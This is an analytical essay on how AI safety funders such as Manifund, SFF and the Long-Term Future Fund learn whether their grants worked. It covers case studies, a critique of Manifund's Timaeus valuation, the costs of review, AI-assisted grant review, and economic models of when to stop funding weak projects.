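*Review of past grants*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a $100,000 grant made in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of making an AI system accept being switched off. Almost two years later, the critic found no sign of the game. The fund manager who had evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but replied that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing and that money had been unusually plentiful at the time. The critic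 claimed to have found many worse cases but wrote about only this one, which doesn't show how often the fund's grants failed.

The FTX Future Fund's regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by June 2022. The fund planned a systematic review that autumn but collapsed in November, and no review appears to be public. Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help some of the grantees affected by the collapse with career transitions. Projects that ended because the fund collapsed may have been good ones.

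The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round announcements list recipients and amounts, so they don't show how often its grants worked. But one of its grantees is also central to Manifund's case for regranting.

### Manifund's best grants

In 2026 Manifund published a list of its regrantors' greatest successes. It had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank all the regrants in retrospect, and listed those ranked first through fifth and eighth. One entry combines two projects that later worked together.

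| Project | Regrants | What followed | Situation when funded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution in 2026 | No earlier research funding |
| Rob Long's work on AI consciousness | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which assessed the welfare of the model Claude Opus 4 | Would otherwise have been applying for jobs |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use | No earlier funding |
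| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Widely used interpretability software; now leads model transparency work at the UK's AISI | Six months into independent research |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Standard test for methods that make models forget such knowledge | Student-led research project |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | Five full-time staff; early reporting on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek | Part-time, with a budget of $35,000 a year |
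| Apollo Research | $335,000 | About 40 staff; tests AI models for scheming | Already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF |

These seven projects received about $741,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million that Manifund counts across 201 projects. This share doesn't measure how often grants succeed, because Manifund chose only its best grants and many of the others are too recent to judge. The list shows that important work can follow tiny grants. Long's grant paid for five weeks of his time, and he called it "absolutely clutch".

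Manifund's staff had been more critical a year earlier. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, picked three favourite regrants and three that were poor fits for the programme. The favourites were Timaeus, ChinaTalk and a survey of AI safety research, which together received about $189,000. The poor fits received $550,000:

- $200,000 went to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark that Richardson feared might speed up AI development.
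- $250,000 went to a publication from the Center for AI Safety. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the centre and became the publication's editor-in-chief.
- $100,000 went to SaferAI, a French policy group that Richardson thought might be growing too fast.

Richardson held these views with low confidence. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, added that the three grants weren't necessarily bad, but objected that they mostly gave large sums to established groups that already had other money. Hendrycks disputed the inclusion of his grant and suggested WMDP as a better example, because it was similar and had had more time to show results. WMDP may well have been worth funding, but if Hendrycks was already close to the work, it is weak evidence that regrantors find projects nobody else has noticed.

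### Did Timaeus pay for the whole programme?

Manifund argues that its $143,000 for Timaeus was enough to justify everything it has spent on regranting. The calculation, in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), treats Timaeus as a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, mostly from SFF ($455,000) and Manifund's regrantors ($143,000).
2. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million.
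3. $32 million is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023.
4. Multiplying $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, compared with $5.2 million for the whole regranting programme to date.

The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them.

| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Manifund's version | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets four sevenths of the credit for Resolution | $21.8 million |
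| Only the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant counts | $5.15 million |
| Each later year's donors take 20% of the imaginary equity | $3.9 million |
| Others would have funded Timaeus anyway, with 80% probability | $1.5 million |
| Growth in Coefficient's giving since 2024 is removed | $1.3 million |

Timaeus may deserve more than 20% of the credit. The four-sevenths figure comes from Resolution's list of its founding team, in which four of the seven people came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's account of the grant names Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and doesn't mention Timaeus. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the regrant no longer covers the programme's cost.

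According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the $160 million also depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Without that $52 million, the regrant's value falls just below the programme's cost.

Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary equity every year, but it doesn't reduce the early donors' stakes when later donors buy in. A real startup investor's share would shrink with each new round. Selling 20% a year from 2024 to 2026 would leave early donors with 51% of their original stake. Selling more than about 12% a year would bring the regrant's value below $5.2 million.

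The growth of the field also inflates the result. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding were $168 million in 2024 and are expected to reach $1 billion or more in 2026. An organisation that only kept its share of that money would see its funding grow about sixfold, which would look like success.

The regrant's value depends mostly on what would have happened without it. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway, and valued the regrant for letting it start several months sooner with more financial security. Chen recalled that regrantors considered Timaeus and Apollo "obviously good" and hesitated only over whose budget the money should come from. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland agrees that the regrant brought the start forward by months, and is fairly sure it also helped Timaeus win later grants. To be worth $5.2 million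 on Manifund's figures, the regrant would need at least a 68% chance of having been decisive. A few months' head start could be valuable if powerful AI is close, but Manifund's calculation doesn't measure that benefit.

Even with perfect inputs, the calculation would measure how much another funder later decided to spend. A startup's valuation reflects what investors expect to get back, whereas Resolution's grant is a budget, and nobody yet knows what the research it funds will achieve. The FTX grants to Alexander's grantees had already shown that a large new funder's enthusiasm may prove little. By the same calculation, SFF's $455,000 for Timaeus was worth $24 million, more than SFF distributed in some entire rounds. Alexander could also claim some credit, because Manifold's founders later created Manifund.

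Timaeus's findings are better evidence for the grant. Its regrantors paid to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Richardson concluded that it was, after Timaeus and its collaborators published many papers and apparently confirmed the field's central idea, that structure forms in distinct phases during training. This looks like a successful exploratory grant, although an independent review by specialists would carry more weight.

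### Can anyone compare the success rates?

After a year, 28 of 33 ACX grantees, or 85%, said they were doing at least as well as expected. Sempere judged that 11 of the 17 Long-Term Future Fund grants he could assess, or 65%, had done at least as well as expected. But the ACX grantees graded themselves, and few of them worked on AI safety, so the gap doesn't show that Alexander chose better projects. Manifund's list has no comparable figure. A fair comparison would have the same outside judges grade a random sample of each funder's grants from the same year, including Coefficient's.

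### Which successes were contrarian?

Most of Manifund's successes look like early grants to people or work that others soon supported. Apollo already had large funders. Bloom worked on interpretability, a popular field, and the regrant mainly gave him more time. Timaeus had the largest funder's support well before Resolution existed. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus, and Manifund reports two Coefficient grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million, although the Shallow Review's list of the agenda's funders omits Coefficient.

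Neuronpedia is harder to classify. It started as an idea for a game, and its founder later switched to building research tools. Chen and Marcus Abramovitch deserve credit for risking a small amount of money on it, but its success doesn't show that they were right about the original proposal. Long worked on an unusual subject, AI consciousness, but he was already one of its leading experts and had good connections at AI companies.

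ChinaTalk is the strongest candidate for a project that other funders had avoided. Joel Becker, one of its regrantors, said philanthropists were scared to fund work on China, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. Coefficient and others later funded it. But ChinaTalk is journalism, so it is stronger evidence that individual judges can find neglected kinds of work than that they can spot unpopular alignment research.

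Manifund's measure would miss a contrarian success that large funders still dislike. If a regrantor backed an alignment agenda in 2023 that proved correct, but neither Coefficient nor anyone else went on to fund it, the calculation Manifund used for Timaeus would value that grant at zero.

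## How do part-time grantmakers learn whether a grant worked?

A grantmaker who works a few hours a month may have to stay in touch with grantees to learn how their grants turned out. Several of these funders ask grantees for very little after paying them, and the person who approved a grant may have left before there is anything to report.

### What funders ask for after paying

According to SFF (2026), it only recommends grants, so it has no reporting requirements of its own. Any requirements come from the organisation that sends the money, and SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. It gives feedback only to applicants it recommended, so the others can't find out whether evaluators understood their idea and disliked it or didn't read far enough to reach it.

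Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, which every recipient has to accept, lets Manifund request a progress report every six months and a final report at the end. The recipient decides when the project has ended by marking it complete. If progress is unsatisfactory, Manifund can stop paying or ask for the unspent money back, but it can't reclaim what the recipient has already spent.

Rob Long praised his regrant in a final report, but Manifund doesn't appear to publish how many projects file one. Its page listing all regrants doesn't include their results.

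Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round chose among applicants who had agreed to post short quarterly updates. Scott Alexander asks his grantees for updates himself, though some send none. EA Funds promises that the Transformative AI Fund will publish quarterly reports with an assessment of impact, and asks donors to judge the fund by them. The reports will include confidential grants in the totals without naming them.

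A funder can make reporting much harder to ignore. The Ontario Trillium Foundation, a public grantmaker in Canada, withholds part of each grant until its staff approve a final report, according to its page *What happens during your grant?*. This would be awkward for small AI safety grants, because a researcher living on six months' pay may need all of it before the work is finished.

Where nobody requires a report, grantmakers often learn how a grant went from the grantee's application for more money. Regrantors can also make a series of small grants and review the work between them. Joel Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, $72,000 in four grants between July and December 2025. In April 2026 he gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a safety group in Sydney, and wrote that his original comment about one of its members had held up well. But people whose projects quietly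 stop don't apply for renewals, so a funder who relies on those applications hears mostly about projects that kept going.

### What it costs to look back

If a careful review takes ten hours and the reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour, the review costs $1,000. That is negligible for a large grant but too much to spend on a very small one.

| Size of grant | Cost of the review as a share of the grant |
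| --- | --- |
| $600 (a regrant for presenting a poster in Tokyo) | 167% |
| $5,000 | 20% |
| $20,000 | 5% |
| $200,000 | 0.5% |
| $1 million | 0.1% |

About half of Manifund's regrants in the 2025 cycle were for $5,000 or less, so reviewing each one this carefully would make little sense. A ten-hour review would also take as much time as Manifund hopes a regrantor will spend on grants in two months. The review would mostly benefit donors, later regrantors and other funders, so a regrantor with spare time has more reason to look for the next project.

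Reviewing a random sample of grants costs much less than reviewing all of them. Manifund's regrantors have backed 201 projects with $5.1 million. Reviewing every project would cost $201,000, or 3.9% of that money, and take one person about a year of full-time work. Reviewing 40 chosen at random would cost $40,000, or 0.8%. If about half the projects had succeeded, the sample's success rate would usually be within 14 percentage points of the true rate. For a programme that gives away $2 million a year, the $40,000 review would pay for itself if its lessons made the next year's grants 2% more valuable.

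A sample of this size would provide little information about individual regrantors, since it would include only about three grants from each. It could also miss the most successful projects. If four of the 201 projects were enormous successes, the sample of 40 would have a 41% chance of including none of them.

A better design would review every large project and a random sample of the rest. In the 2025 cycle, the six projects that received a regrant of $50,000 or more accounted for about $935,000 of the $2 million total. Reviewing those six and 24 smaller ones would cost $30,000, or 1.5% of the cycle's money. To estimate an overall success rate, the reviewers would have to give the 24 smaller projects extra weight, because each represents several unreviewed ones.

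Random audits also give grantees who are never chosen a reason to keep records. OTF audits a random sample of its grants and can pick one even after it has closed. Those audits check whether grantees followed the rules, but a funder could also use random sampling to find out whether the work was any good.

### Who remembers

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman complains that nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. The evaluators, most of them new, got little training, and by default they couldn't see what professional grantmakers already knew about the applicants.

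*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* goes further and claims that SFF has no institutional knowledge. SFF's organisers called this an overstatement and replied that three to six of each round's six to twelve evaluators usually return, that paid staff help run every round, and that the 30 to 40 speculators stay on from year to year.

Both accounts can be true. If three of twelve evaluators return, most of the panel is new, but a returning evaluator may still remember last year's argument about an applicant. That evaluator won't necessarily know what the applicant did with the money, though, and nobody has the job of finding out. Speculators are better placed to learn, because they see new proposals throughout the year and have continuing budgets.

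SFF may already have some of the records it needs for a good retrospective. Its software saves every edit that evaluators make to their notes, so staff could recover what a supporter expected of a project in 2026. They could then compare that with what had happened by 2028, but somebody would first have to collect the results.

Unusual projects can benefit when grantmakers forget earlier decisions. SFF encourages rejected applicants to try again, partly because different people will probably read the new application. The new readers may like a theory that bored the last panel, but they may also not know that a group wasted its last grant.

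Habryka thinks an S-process can preserve knowledge much better than Coefficient Giving does, though he concedes that this is largely unproven. Lightcone Commons could test his view. If it manages to run monthly rounds with many of the same evaluators, those evaluators will see projects develop instead of reviewing them once a year.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to describe its grantmaking in public narrative payout reports. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covered 141 grants worth $5.36 million. According to Manifund, the fund published no later narrative report. It kept adding grants to a public database until it closed in August 2026, but the entries don't record how the managers weighed their decisions.

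What remains of the old fund's knowledge is mostly in its managers' memories. Caleb Parikh is advising the Transformative AI Fund, and writes in *Closing the LTFF* that he hopes this will carry over some of what the old fund learned. Several other managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons or the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Their experience will probably remain useful to the people they work with, but an outsider starting a new fund can't consult it.

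### Why results seldom reach the judge

Regrantors may stop making grants before the research they funded produces results. Of the 22 people who have made regrants through Manifund, eight made none in the 2025 cycle and two more gave only $100 each. If an early grant by one of those ten turns out badly, they may not make another grant in which to apply the lesson. Becker, by contrast, began regranting in 2023, joined METR's technical staff in 2025 and still makes grants, so he can use what he learned from his early ones.

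Regrantors' budgets depend only loosely on results. Manifund compares these budgets to votes that go to experts with good track records, and says they resemble retroactive funding for good work. In 2023, Manifund explained that the programme's original design let donors increase the budgets of regrantors who were doing a good job. The 2026 plan includes top-ups for people who are "making exciting grants". But a grant can look exciting as soon as it is announced, and few projects have finished by the end of the same year, so a top-up within that year mostly rewards a regrantor for choices that other people find promising.

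In an S-process, a good record in earlier rounds may help an evaluator win the funders' trust and so a larger budget, but no rule requires it. Stein-Perlman adds that the budget is indirectly related to the time an evaluator puts in.

Direct grantors on Lightcone Commons get faster feedback, because they could learn within weeks whether the next round will refund a grant. But a refund shows only that other evaluators also like the project, not that the work succeeded.

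Tying budgets closely to measured success could also do harm. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor describes trying to improve the whole funding system instead of the apparent return on their own grants. This meant sharing information with other regrantors, publicly posting grant evaluations, and backing people who were unknown or didn't realise they should ask for money. A regrantor competing for next year's budget would have less reason to do any of this, and could improve their record by adding $5,000 to projects that were already doing well.

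### Writing down a prediction

A judge who never wrote down what they expected from a grant can easily come to believe they expected whatever happened. Even at the Long-Term Future Fund, managers made a rough calculation for only 5–20% of grants, according to a guess by someone replying for the fund in 2023. Such a calculation needn't include a prediction that anyone could check later. Coefficient Giving's staff do forecast the success of their grants, as described earlier.

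FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research and forecasting tools, has tried forecasting whether AI safety proposals will achieve specific outcomes. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, success means a leading AI company or a government AI safety institute documents using those tools in an official model evaluation. For the campaign group ControlAI, it means a sitting member of a parliament signs a public campaign statement. Citations and social media attention don't count. FutureSearch left out proposals that didn't fit this kind of outcome, such as community spaces and projects to raise public awareness.

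Regrantors could add a forecast to each grant in a few minutes. Four of them gave Transluce $10,000 each in March 2026, and each could have included a probability of success in the public comment. It would take years to judge one person's forecasts, since the average regrantor made about ten grants in the 2025 cycle. Someone who gave each of ten grants a 20% chance of success would see no successes 11% of the time even if the forecasts were exactly right. Pooled forecasts are more useful. If regrantors had given each of the cycle's 146 grants a 20% chance, they would have expected about 29 successes, and only 15 would suggest that they had been too optimistic.

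Forecasting favours work with a clear endpoint. It is easy to check whether a government institute uses a tool, but it could take a decade to learn whether a theory of agents matters. For theoretical work, a regrantor could predict something smaller, such as whether the researcher will prove a particular result or whether a named sceptic will change their mind.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI could make it affordable to review every grant. If a model gathered the evidence and a person spent one hour checking each project, reviewing all 201 Manifund projects would cost about $20,000 plus computing, half the price of the 40 full reviews.

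Manifund had Anthropic's Claude rank its past regrants for the 2026 list of successes. Manifund thought Claude had done "a pretty good job", but this is weak evidence that the ranking was accurate, because staff saw it before choosing their own favourites and so their choices weren't independent of it. Several projects on the list had also worked with Anthropic or supplied tools that it uses. That doesn't show bias, but repeating the ranking with another company's model would be an easy way to check for it.

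An earlier Manifund tool shows how an AI review can go wrong. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) describes a program that searches the web for information on topics such as the team's expertise, scores each topic, and has Claude combine the scores into an overall rating. One user tried it on an applicant they knew and got a surprisingly low score. The program had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, although the proposal contained plenty. Nottingham expected the tool to be useful mainly for flagging projects that a person should look into. Models have improved a great deal since then, but one that relies on web searches can still miss work that a grantee never published. Sempere ran into the same problem when he graded the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by hand.

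Research on AI scoring deals mostly with proposals. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) found that AI scores were weaker than experts' but might help screen applications or break ties. Their sample was small and came from an old funding call. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Spanish funder La Caixa already uses AI to pick out proposals unlikely to succeed, which people check quickly before rejecting them.

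Checking such scores against expert judgment is difficult because experts often disagree. The same paper cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals. If experts agreed as little about finished projects, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would require averaging 12 reviews per project. At $1,000 a review, doing this for 40 projects would cost $480,000, more than twice as much as having one person review everything.

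It would take less work to have the model collect facts and let people decide how much those facts matter. A reviewer can quickly confirm whether a paper appeared, who uses a piece of software or whether an organisation still exists, provided the model links each claim to its source. Reviewers should check a random selection of the projects the model ranked low as well as those it ranked high, because otherwise they won't discover the successes it missed. Grantees should be able to correct mistakes before publication. A short final report from each grantee would help more than a better search tool.

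The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* describes one way to test the harder judgements. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in public. It plans to compare AI evaluations with more than 100 of these expert evaluations, including the experts' ratings, their stated uncertainty and the criticisms they agreed on. The papers it evaluates are mainly in economics and policy, so AI safety funders would need to collect similar expert evaluations in their own field.

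Comparing an AI with a funder's past decisions is easier but less useful. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes testing an AI ranking of proposals this way because there was no objective list of the right choices. An AI that matched those decisions perfectly would repeat every mistake in them and reject the same contrarian projects.

Reviewers could draw a sample of grants across funders from Trace, Manifund's grants database. *Announcing Trace* reports more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, and anyone can download the data. Trace is least complete for some of the funders that outsiders know least about. It itemises only 9% of the money it estimates AISTOF has given, so a random sample would leave out the grants that make up the rest.

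Manifund also wants to estimate the impact of whole funds, using spreadsheets made by its staff or by Claude. In *What happened to impact markets*, it suggests comparing AISTOF, Longview, Lightcone Commons, Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic. Such a comparison could help donors, but Manifund competes with some of these funders for donations and handles payments for AISTOF. An outside group should choose the sample and publish all the results, including those for Manifund's own regrants.

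With any of these methods, judges learn about the good projects they rejected only if somebody looks for those too. The grantmaking.ai round would be a good place to start, since most of its application details are public. Reviewers there endorsed 58 projects that received no money from the round. Following up on them would show whether any succeeded anyway, but not what the others might have done with a grant.

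## Do many funders end weak projects sooner, or keep them alive?

Learning that a project has failed saves money only if its funders then stop paying for it. In the earlier bandit example, each extra year on a failed project lost the funder 9 units of value, and by the third year the whole trial had become a mistake. Economic theory gives a reason to expect many small funders to stop sooner than one large one, but a project that loses one funder can apply to the others, which could keep it alive longer.

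### Why a large lender keeps paying

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, offer an explanation for why socialist states kept rescuing unprofitable firms. In their model, the money already spent on a poor project is gone whatever happens, so it makes sense for the lender to rescue the project if the next payment will bring in more than it costs.

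Here is a version with invented numbers:

- Applicants know whether their own projects are good or poor, but lenders find out only after paying the first $100,000.
- A good project repays $150,000 after a year.
- A poor project has produced nothing by then. It needs another $100,000 to finish, and is then worth either $500,000 or nothing.
- The lender can improve a poor project's odds by supervising it. Supervision that gives a probability *a* of success costs $500,000 × *a*².

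A large lender does best by supervising a poor project enough to give it a 50% chance of success. The supervision costs $125,000 and the project yields $250,000 on average, so the lender gets back a net $125,000 of the $200,000 it lends and loses $75,000. It would lose $100,000 by stopping after the first year, so it pays for the second. People with poor projects apply because they expect it to do so.

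Now suppose each lender has only $100,000. The first lender has to bring in a second one, which can't see how well the first has supervised the project. If the second lender expects a 50% chance of success, it will ask for $200,000 of the $500,000. That leaves the first lender with less to gain, so it supervises only enough for a 30% chance. The second lender foresees this and asks for $333,000, which reduces supervision further, to a 17% chance. At those odds it would need $600,000, which is more than the project could pay, so no deal is possible and the project stops.

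In the model, people lose out if their projects stop halfway, so those with poor projects no longer apply to the small lenders. If eight of ten people have good projects, the large lender funds all ten and earns $250,000, while the small lenders fund only the eight good ones and earn $400,000.

This deterrent may not work for research grants. Dewatripont and Maskin find that if people benefit even from a project that stops early, those with poor projects apply under either system. Many researchers would like six months' salary to try an idea, even if nobody renews it. Those with poor ideas may also believe their ideas are good. Small funders could still save money by stopping weak projects, but the threat of stopping wouldn't improve the pool of applicants.

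The large funder's problem is worse when the funder is a charity. A lender that counts benefits to everyone, including the people it funds, has more reason to keep funding a weak project than one that counts only its own profit. A foundation that worries about a grantee's staff losing their jobs likewise has more reason to continue a grant.

A lender's uncommitted money matters more than its total wealth. A regrantor who has spent most of a $100,000 budget can't rescue a weak project, but a small fund that has just received a large donation can. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes a model in which a lender drops poor old projects if it has good enough new ones, so even a large foundation has a reason to stop funding weak projects if it has many strong applicants. But Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, and renewing a familiar grantee may take less of it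 than investigating a new one.

### Good projects that need longer

The same threat can end good research that takes time. Suppose the eight capable applicants could instead choose a slow project that costs $200,000 over two years, is certain to return $500,000, and looks exactly like a poor project after one year. If they all chose it, a large lender would earn about $2.05 million from the ten applicants, after losses on the two poor projects.

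Small lenders might never see these projects. Capable applicants who expect no second year of funding will choose the quick project that earns $50,000. Anyone who does ask for a second year then probably has a poor project, so lenders are right to refuse. Dewatripont and Maskin show that a market can remain in this pattern even if nearly all applicants are capable.

A mathematical theory of agents could easily look like a failure after a year, so a researcher who depends on six-month grants is safer proposing a quick experiment on an existing model. Funders could offer theorists longer grants, but would then take longer to drop the theories that fail.

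### When continuing requires agreement

*R&D Financing and the Boundary and Ownership Structure of the Firm* (Huang and Xu, 2002) applies the idea to research whose prospects nobody knows at the start. After the first stage, the researcher learns before the funders do whether the project is bad, and can quit or continue in the hope that they will fund a rescue. A single funder will pay for the rescue once its earlier spending is sunk, so the researcher continues even if the project is bad.

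Two funders with different expertise may be unable to rescue a weak project even if both have plenty of money. In the model, there are two possible rescue plans, and each funder has private information about which would work. Each would gain from the plan that its own information counts against, so neither can trust the other's report. Choosing a plan at random would lose money on average, so they close the project, and the researcher, who foresees this, quits early.

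Huang and Xu conclude that joint funding suits highly uncertain research, while a single owner suits safer work. Some evidence from the drug industry supports this. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies with more research alliances invented more new kinds of drug. But this may be because better companies attract more partners, and the finding doesn't show that alliances dropped failing drugs sooner.

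The larger difficulty is that Huang and Xu's funders have to agree before a project can continue, while in pluralistic funding one willing funder is enough. Their theory therefore fits projects that are too expensive for any single judge to fund. A team that needs $500,000 from regrantors with $100,000 each must persuade five of them, while an independent researcher who needs $40,000 must persuade only one. Many small funders should therefore be more likely to end expensive projects than cheap ones.

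### Ten chances to find a supporter

Suppose each of ten independent funders has an 8% chance of funding a weak project. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%.

The table extends this to yearly renewals, assuming funders judge the project anew each year. In the last column, all ten funders share one verdict half the time and decide independently the other half.

| | One funder | Ten independent funders | Ten funders with correlated judgement |
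| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renewed once | 8% | 57% | 32% |
| Renewed three years running | 0.05% | 18% | 3% |

Judging projects afresh each year helps to end weak ones, because a project that got lucky once has to get lucky again. If instead a funder who says yes keeps saying yes, the project with ten independent funders has a 57% chance of lasting all three years.

These figures assume that a single funder judges its own grantee as impartially as a new funder would. If sunk costs or embarrassment lead it to renew 60% of its weak projects, it renews slightly more of them than ten new funders would. But adding funders doesn't remove the original one, and a weak project that can ask that funder and nine others has an 81% chance of renewal. Dispersed funding ends more weak projects only if it makes the original funder much more willing to stop, or leaves that funder without the money to continue.

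Reapplying takes effort, which limits how long weak projects survive. An applicant who asks the ten funders one at a time would make about seven applications on average before succeeding or running out of funders. At 20 hours each, that would be about 140 hours of work, and some people would give up first. Those who persist may be the most determined or have the fewest other options.

### What the later funder doesn't know

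A funder approached late in this process faces adverse selection, because better-informed funders may already have turned the applicant down. Suppose 20% of projects are good, and each funder independently approves 40% of good projects and 8% of weak ones. If a funder is the first to see each project, about 56% of the projects it approves will be good. If three others have already rejected every project it sees, only about 26% will be. A funder who doesn't know about those rejections will be far too confident in the projects it approves.

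Linch Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) describes this problem from inside the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund rarely published its reasons for rejecting people. Some reasons depended on private information, and writing them up took time and could humiliate applicants or discourage others from applying. Other funders often didn't ask, and applicants didn't always mention that the fund had turned them down.

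Linch Zhang gives anonymised examples of rejections, with some details changed. One applicant had produced no results from an earlier research grant and gave no explanation. Others had produced results too mediocre to justify more money, which was "maybe the most common" reason on the list. In another case, a fund manager found credible evidence of serious misconduct. Many of these projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors.

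Some donors paid for projects without checking whether the fund had approved them. They told one of its managers that they had been confident the fund would pay for the projects and that they could move faster. The fund had already rejected several of them. Donors who mean to speed up a grant may therefore be paying for a project the fund has turned down.

The funder who rejects a project can also be wrong. Linch Zhang was looking into minor concerns about an applicant when another grantmaker funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. None of the concerns turned out to be justified, so the less cautious funder probably did better.

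In a reply, Austin Chen doubted that Manifund should spend much effort on adverse selection. He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all yields 600 units before costs, so missing the great project would be worse than funding the bad ones. If two projects did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all would lose 1,000 units. Chen thinks the first case is more realistic. Even then, funding everything would be worthwhile only if the grants cost less than 6 units of value each.

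A rejection is useful information only if the funder can tell good projects from weak ones. If most funders reject good contrarian projects as often as weak ones, a later funder learns almost nothing about a contrarian project's quality from three rejections. The later funder should take a rejection seriously if it was based on an earlier grant that produced nothing, and give it much less weight if it came from people who dislike the whole approach.

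### Should funders share their rejections?

Suppose the first of ten funders tells the other nine whenever it rejects a project. Each of the nine then has a 50% chance of declining without looking further, and otherwise decides independently as before. This lowers a weak project's chance of funding from 57% to 36%. But it also lowers the chance from 80% to 58% for a good contrarian project that each funder, deciding independently, would have a 15% chance of funding.

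If there are nine weak projects for every good contrarian one, sharing prevents about 1.8 weak grants and loses 0.22 good ones. Sharing is better unless a good project is worth more than about nine grants. Funders who practice hits-based giving often hope for more than that, so they should be wary of a system that gives one early rejection so much weight.

Funders can reduce this problem by sharing facts instead of verdicts. A report such as "We paid for six months of work and received nothing" helps another funder stop a failed project, whereas a verdict such as "We didn't find the theory promising" mainly passes on one funder's taste. Sharing facts about misconduct is harder, because an accusation can be wrong and the applicant may never learn of it.

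Common applications make both reapplying and sharing easier. When Lightcone Commons opened in 2026, it had already imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and Habryka hoped to exchange more with other funders. Participating funds can also bring in proposals they are already evaluating. Applicants can then reach many new judges with almost no extra work, which removes one of the limits on weak projects, the effort of applying again.

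The same platform encourages evaluators to share their assessments with all participating funders and each other, although they can restrict who sees them. A funder can then learn why someone else doubts a project before paying for it. SFF's evaluators have less help learning about such doubts, and Stein-Perlman suggests in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF may not be set up to deal with adverse selection.

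Common applications could keep more or fewer weak projects alive, depending on how much evaluators learn from one another. If evaluators share only applications, a weak project gets more chances at funding. If they also share evidence about past results, the project could get more chances and still be less likely to be funded.

### What happens when funders can stop

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, gives its staff unusual freedom to end projects early or change their length or size. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, programme directors also have a duty to recommend ending projects that fall short.

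*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study how staff used these powers. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than others that ended up a similar size. This suggests that staff mostly cut projects that were already struggling, although the cuts themselves may also have done some harm.

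The record of ARPA-E, a single funder, shows that a central funder can respond to failure if someone has the time, information and authority. A part-time regrantor has the authority not to renew a grant but may lack the time and information.

Venture capital is a closer comparison to regranting. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as testing a startup became cheaper, many investors adopted a "spray and pray" approach. They gave a little money and little oversight to more startups, and abandoned more of them. An early draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), describes the founders as young and unproven, as many regrantees are.

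These investors could stop funding a startup without having overseen it closely, because early tests revealed a lot about its prospects. Investment shifted towards ideas that were quick and cheap to test, and a smaller share went to complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less. Dewatripont and Maskin's model predicts a similar loss of slow projects. Small funders may therefore be good at dropping failed software tools and bad at judging when to give up on a theory.

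The investors' higher rate of abandonment also doesn't show how many startups ended. A startup that loses one investor can look for another, just as a researcher can look for another funder. But investors have a stronger reason than research funders do to be careful about backing a project someone else has dropped, because they lose their own money if it fails.

### AI safety projects that lost a funder

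Public records contain few clear cases of an AI safety project losing its funding because its results were poor. The closest are Linch Zhang's anonymous examples, in which the Long-Term Future Fund refused more money to people whose earlier work had disappointed. Many projects on Zhang's list found other funders, but Zhang doesn't say whether these did.

AI Safety Camp, which puts people in teams to try AI safety research, shows how one group of judges can sustain a project that others don't choose. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for it, all from the Freedom Track and none from the Main Track, the Fairness Track or the synthetic evaluator. The camp could collect $110,000 of that only by raising matching donations. A panel that required broader support might have given it nothing. But the award doesn't show that the camp was weak or that an earlier funder had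 dropped it, and the other tracks' evaluators may have left it for the Freedom Track to fund.

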